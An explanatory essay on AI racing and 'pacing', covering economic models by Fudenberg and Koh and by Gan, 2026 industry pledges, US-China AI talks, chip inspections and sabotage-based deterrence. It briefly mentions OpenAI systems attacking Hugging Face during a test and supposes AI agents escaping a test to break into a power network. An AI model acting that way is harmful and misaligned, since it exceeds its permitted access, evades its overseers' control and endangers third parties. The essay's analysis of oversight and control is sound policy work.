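In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two profit-seeking firms. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast its capability grows, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety, meaning the level of AI capability that researchers and institutions can cope with, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

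A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both stay level with safety, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow at only g(α − β) but there is no disaster. Suppose racing firms face a constant hazard λ, the rate at which disasters strike, and discount future profits at rate r. For each £1 of current profit, the two choices are worth

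pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the hazard λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the growth that both firms give up by slowing down together. If safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5) and α − β is 0.1, the hazard must be at least 0.05, or about 5% a year.

But neither firm can choose joint pacing on its own. If the leading firm slows to the pace of safety and its rival doesn't, the leader's profit growth falls by (1 − g)α. Slowing alone is therefore worthwhile only when λ is above (1 − g)α, which is higher than the cutoff for slowing together. With the table's invented values (α = 0.3, β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and r = 0.15), the cutoff is 5% a year for slowing together and 15% a year for slowing alone.

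| Hazard while racing | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | £10 | £14.29 | Racing |
| 10% a year | £10 | £6.67 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% a year | £10 | £4 | Pacing |

At 10%, the firms are in an assurance game. Racing reduces each firm's value by a third, but neither can avoid this loss by slowing down alone. They can both keep to the slower pace if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up.

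At 2%, neither firm is trapped, since both earn more by racing. The public might still be much worse off, because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted everyone else's losses.

Faster safety research helps in this model because it reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the first cutoff from 5% to 2%. Firms that care more about future profits are also more willing to pace when getting further ahead of safety research increases the danger.

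Whether rivals can slow down also depends on where they start. AI that is already ahead of safety stays dangerous during a pause, so firms still risk disaster while they wait for safety to catch up. With the 10% hazard in the table, two equally capable firms do better to wait only if safety can catch up within about three and a quarter years; otherwise, they race. If one firm is ahead, pacing requires it to let its rival catch up, which is hard for a company to accept when having the best model lets it charge more.

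### Why secrecy makes it harder

In the analysis so far, each firm sees the other's capability immediately, but real developers can keep a new AI model to themselves for months. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and releasing it. During the delay, a firm can race without its rival noticing. Once the rival finds out, it can race too, but no faster than the first firm, so it never closes the gap.

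With the numbers in the table, the formula implies that pacing can survive a delay of up to nearly six years at a hazard of 10%, but only about one year at 6%. At 15% or more, pacing survives any delay. These lengths depend on invented growth rates, so they don't apply to real companies. But it should hold more widely that the less firms fear disaster, the less secrecy their agreement can survive.

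The model may understate the harm of secrecy because it treats an unreleased AI system as earning nothing and endangering nobody. But OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face during a test, not while customers were using them. A developer can also use an unreleased system to speed up its own research.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for example through "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company and track what it is building. They give METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, as an example.

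### How much of the speed comes from wanting to be first?

A developer has two selfish reasons to go faster than its industry as a whole would choose. It wants to beat its rivals, and it ignores the part of the danger from its speed that falls on others, called the hazard externality. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, separates the two in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

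Gan models three laboratories during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory puts 5% of its computing power into safety and decides how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn, which makes every later stage less dangerous. A common rule would set the same research share for all three laboratories, at the level that maximises their combined payoff.

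| | Racing | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for capability research | 50% | 0.06% |
| Length of the takeoff | 18 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 5.8% |

The takeoff ends even under the common rule because computing power keeps doubling every six months and 0.06% of it eventually becomes a large amount.

The difference comes from how much added safety each laboratory requires before it will wait a month. Under the common rule, a month's wait is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by 0.25%, the monthly discount rate. A racing laboratory bears only a third of the danger it adds, so it requires three times as much, or 0.75%. It also falls behind in the race by waiting, which raises the requirement by another 7.5 percentage points, to about 8.3%.

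The contest accounts for less of the risk than those figures suggest, and its share depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing only the contest cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, while removing only the hazard externality cuts it to 33%. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that share falls to 44%.

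The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose to spend 50% on research. The model therefore can't show that real companies race this hard. It also can't reproduce the 50% share if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for the chance of catastrophe, though those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed.

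No government has proposed anything close to a rule that stops nearly all capability research. If the common rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, its best result would be a 30-month takeoff with a 47% chance of catastrophe.

A laboratory that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the others slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. Still, anyone who believed the model's inputs would have good reason to want that reduction, and one laboratory in three could hardly be expected to deliver much more than a third of the benefit.

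Gan also finds that the laboratories would slow to the common rule's pace if each published every capability finding immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each would fully share the danger its research added. Real open-weight releases are very different, because developers publish late, keep much of their research private and also share their findings with foreign rivals.

### What companies promised in 2026

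"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. It asked for the means to slow down together rather than for an immediate slowdown.

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower capability development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: embedded outside evaluators, coordination within the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also said they supported pacing.

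Evaluators could help rivals discover sooner that a company is racing, as long as the company lets them report what they see to people outside it. They don't slow anyone down by themselves, and an evaluator who reports only to the company's managers does nothing to reassure its competitors.

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Gan describes its four layers:

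- controls that monitor what a company's models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties, no limit on speed and no duty to publish the audits. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a White House statement on deadlines agreed at a meeting with the six companies on 3 December. The companies promised to hire the auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to announce a timetable for technical controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

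Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much such measures could achieve if they led companies to do more safety work. If each laboratory put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Part of the benefit would be lost because the laboratories would race harder in response. If they did the same safety work and also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%. The model does not cover how well real audits work, so the accord could do better or worse than this.

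### What the American and Chinese governments agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. They discussed AI guardrails at an earlier meeting that year but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September, the two governments held what *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls their first AI dialogue. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026), a Xinhua report, describes the exchanges as candid and constructive, and as part of wider trade consultations.

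At the White House later that month, the leaders agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The two sides' accounts differed even on what to call the talks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Express Tribune reported that China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

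A warning channel could be useful without slowing anyone down. If a company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might mistake this for an American attack. A quick message could prevent a dangerous response if they believed it. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither side had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

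Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had larger hopes for the dialogue. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That could help both countries find dangerous models, but neither would learn from it what the other was building.

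The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The next day he sounded more open to regulation. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. These remarks are consistent if Trump objects to an international regulator but not to a deal between two governments. He has not published any such deal.

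Bessent announced the most specific result on television. He said the two presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry wrote only of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, without naming any limits on military systems.

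Even Bessent's version doesn't specify how much control humans must keep. A commander might have to approve each strike, or might approve a whole campaign and let AI choose every target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. The understanding could be broader than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it would not slow AI development, which Bessent treated as a separate matter in which the United States "must stay ahead".

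Trump and Xi's next chance to put something in writing is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Amar Ujala's *फ्लोरिडा में जी-20 शिखर सम्मेलन* (2026) reports that they are expected to meet there for the fourth time since May. Trump said in early December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026).

### What inspectors would have to see

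An agreement to slow down, unlike a promise to take care, requires each side to be able to check how fast the other is moving. Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are, what they are used for, and how capable the unreleased models have become.

Large groups of chips are hard to hide. A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100s needs roughly 140 megawatts of electricity, including cooling, and satellites can often spot a power supply that large. But 750 of those chips need only about one megawatt and could fit in an ordinary building. Inspectors could also compare chipmakers' sales records with the chips they find, which is easier while only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

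Checking what the chips are doing is harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would pick some chips at random and check that the snapshots match the training the developer has declared. If a developer secretly uses 5% of its chips for forbidden work, inspectors who check 100 random chips have a 99% chance of picking at least one of them. If the developer uses only 1%, the chance is 63%. The method can't detect training on chips the inspectors don't know about.

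A rule like Gan's would also require inspectors to distinguish research from serving customers, since companies use the same chips for both. This is getting harder because in reinforcement learning a model produces a huge number of practice answers, which from outside can look much like answering customers. A developer can also improve its models by finding a better method, which may need no extra chips. Inspectors would therefore have to test unreleased models as well.

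Within one country, a law could give inspectors access to every company. Under an agreement between countries, inspectors would have to enter buildings that may hold military work and trade secrets. Concern about trade secrets helped to defeat inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. But inspectors only need to find a serious breach before it gives the cheat a lead that others can't close. Since leads in AI last only a few months, that probably means finding it within weeks.

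### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Another proposal relies on the threat of sabotage, rather than inspections, to deter states from rushing to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state started such a project, its rivals would first spy on it, then secretly corrupt the AI's training or damage the equipment. If that failed, they could openly attack the state's data centres or power plants.

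The threat requires no treaty and very little trust, and states have carried out similar sabotage before. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want states to make the threat less dangerous by agreeing on what would provoke each kind of attack and by building data centres far from cities.

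Their critics doubt that a state would know when to strike. A state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, but it would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeds, when the evidence is still ambiguous. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies who watch chips and electricity could miss a project that advances through better algorithms. They could also mistake an ordinary data centre for a dangerous one, and an attack based on that mistake could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence is still the best option available, and its supporters can point out that AI companies are easy to spy on.

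Sabotage might also achieve little. A developer can keep copies of its model in several places, so bombing one data centre might delay the developer by only a few months. Iran replaced its sabotaged centrifuges and went on enriching uranium.

A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to hide its data centres, guard its researchers and build underground. These measures make AI development harder to observe, so relying on sabotage could weaken the inspections that a negotiated slowdown would need. The threat seems most credible against one huge, visible national project. It fits the present situation less well, because several companies are improving their models every few months and there is no obvious moment for a rival to attack.

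### Would pacing protect the leading companies?

Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect dominant companies. Those companies can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up can't, and rules that stop others from catching up would help them keep their prices high.

A limit can apply only to the frontier. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the follower moves as fast as it likes until it catches up. Under such a limit, the leaders would lose the advantage they charge for.

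Much would depend on who sets the pace. Gan's common rule is the one that suits the laboratories best, and his calculation leaves out customers and others who would suffer in a catastrophe. His model doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether customers would pay more. He also notes that the accord's regular meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns. A government could reduce that danger by setting the limit itself and continuing to ban agreements on prices.

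### What would delay cost?

If advanced AI would cure diseases and make people richer, slowing it down means some people will needlessly die or stay poor. Trump's remark about trillions of dollars of value is a version of this objection.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how much danger it removes. Gan's common rule delays the end of the takeoff by 51 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 5.8%. If a catastrophe would wipe out all of AI's benefits and every year of benefits counts equally, the delay is worthwhile as long as the benefits would last more than about six years. If the same delay cut the chance only from 2% to 1%, the benefits would have to last about 420 years to justify it. A catastrophe would also destroy much besides the benefits of AI, which strengthens the case for delay in both examples.

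Pacing also doesn't stop people from using the AI that already exists. In Gan's model, laboratories shift computing power from research to their customers. Since adoption is slow, hospitals and factories could keep gaining from today's models for some time even if no better ones appeared. Pacing could still delay benefits that require a more capable system, such as a cure that current models can't find.

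### Would restraint favour whoever cheats?

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme is a good reason to take this objection seriously. An honest developer that slows down while another races in secret may lose its lead without becoming any safer.

How much a country loses when its rival cheats on an agreement to slow down depends on how far ahead it started and how soon it finds out. If Chinese models were seven months behind when American companies halved their speed, Chinese companies that kept their old pace would need about 14 months to catch up, or longer if they had relied on copying American advances. The United States could return to full speed if it discovered the cheating before then.

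A government that secretly broke an agreement to slow down could also build an AI system that nobody can control, which would endanger it along with everyone else. Most treaty-breakers don't face that kind of risk. It gives a government a strong reason not to cheat if it believes in the danger, but no reason if it thinks the danger is exaggerated. An agreement with a government that doubts the danger would have to depend on inspections and on the threat that everyone else will start racing again.
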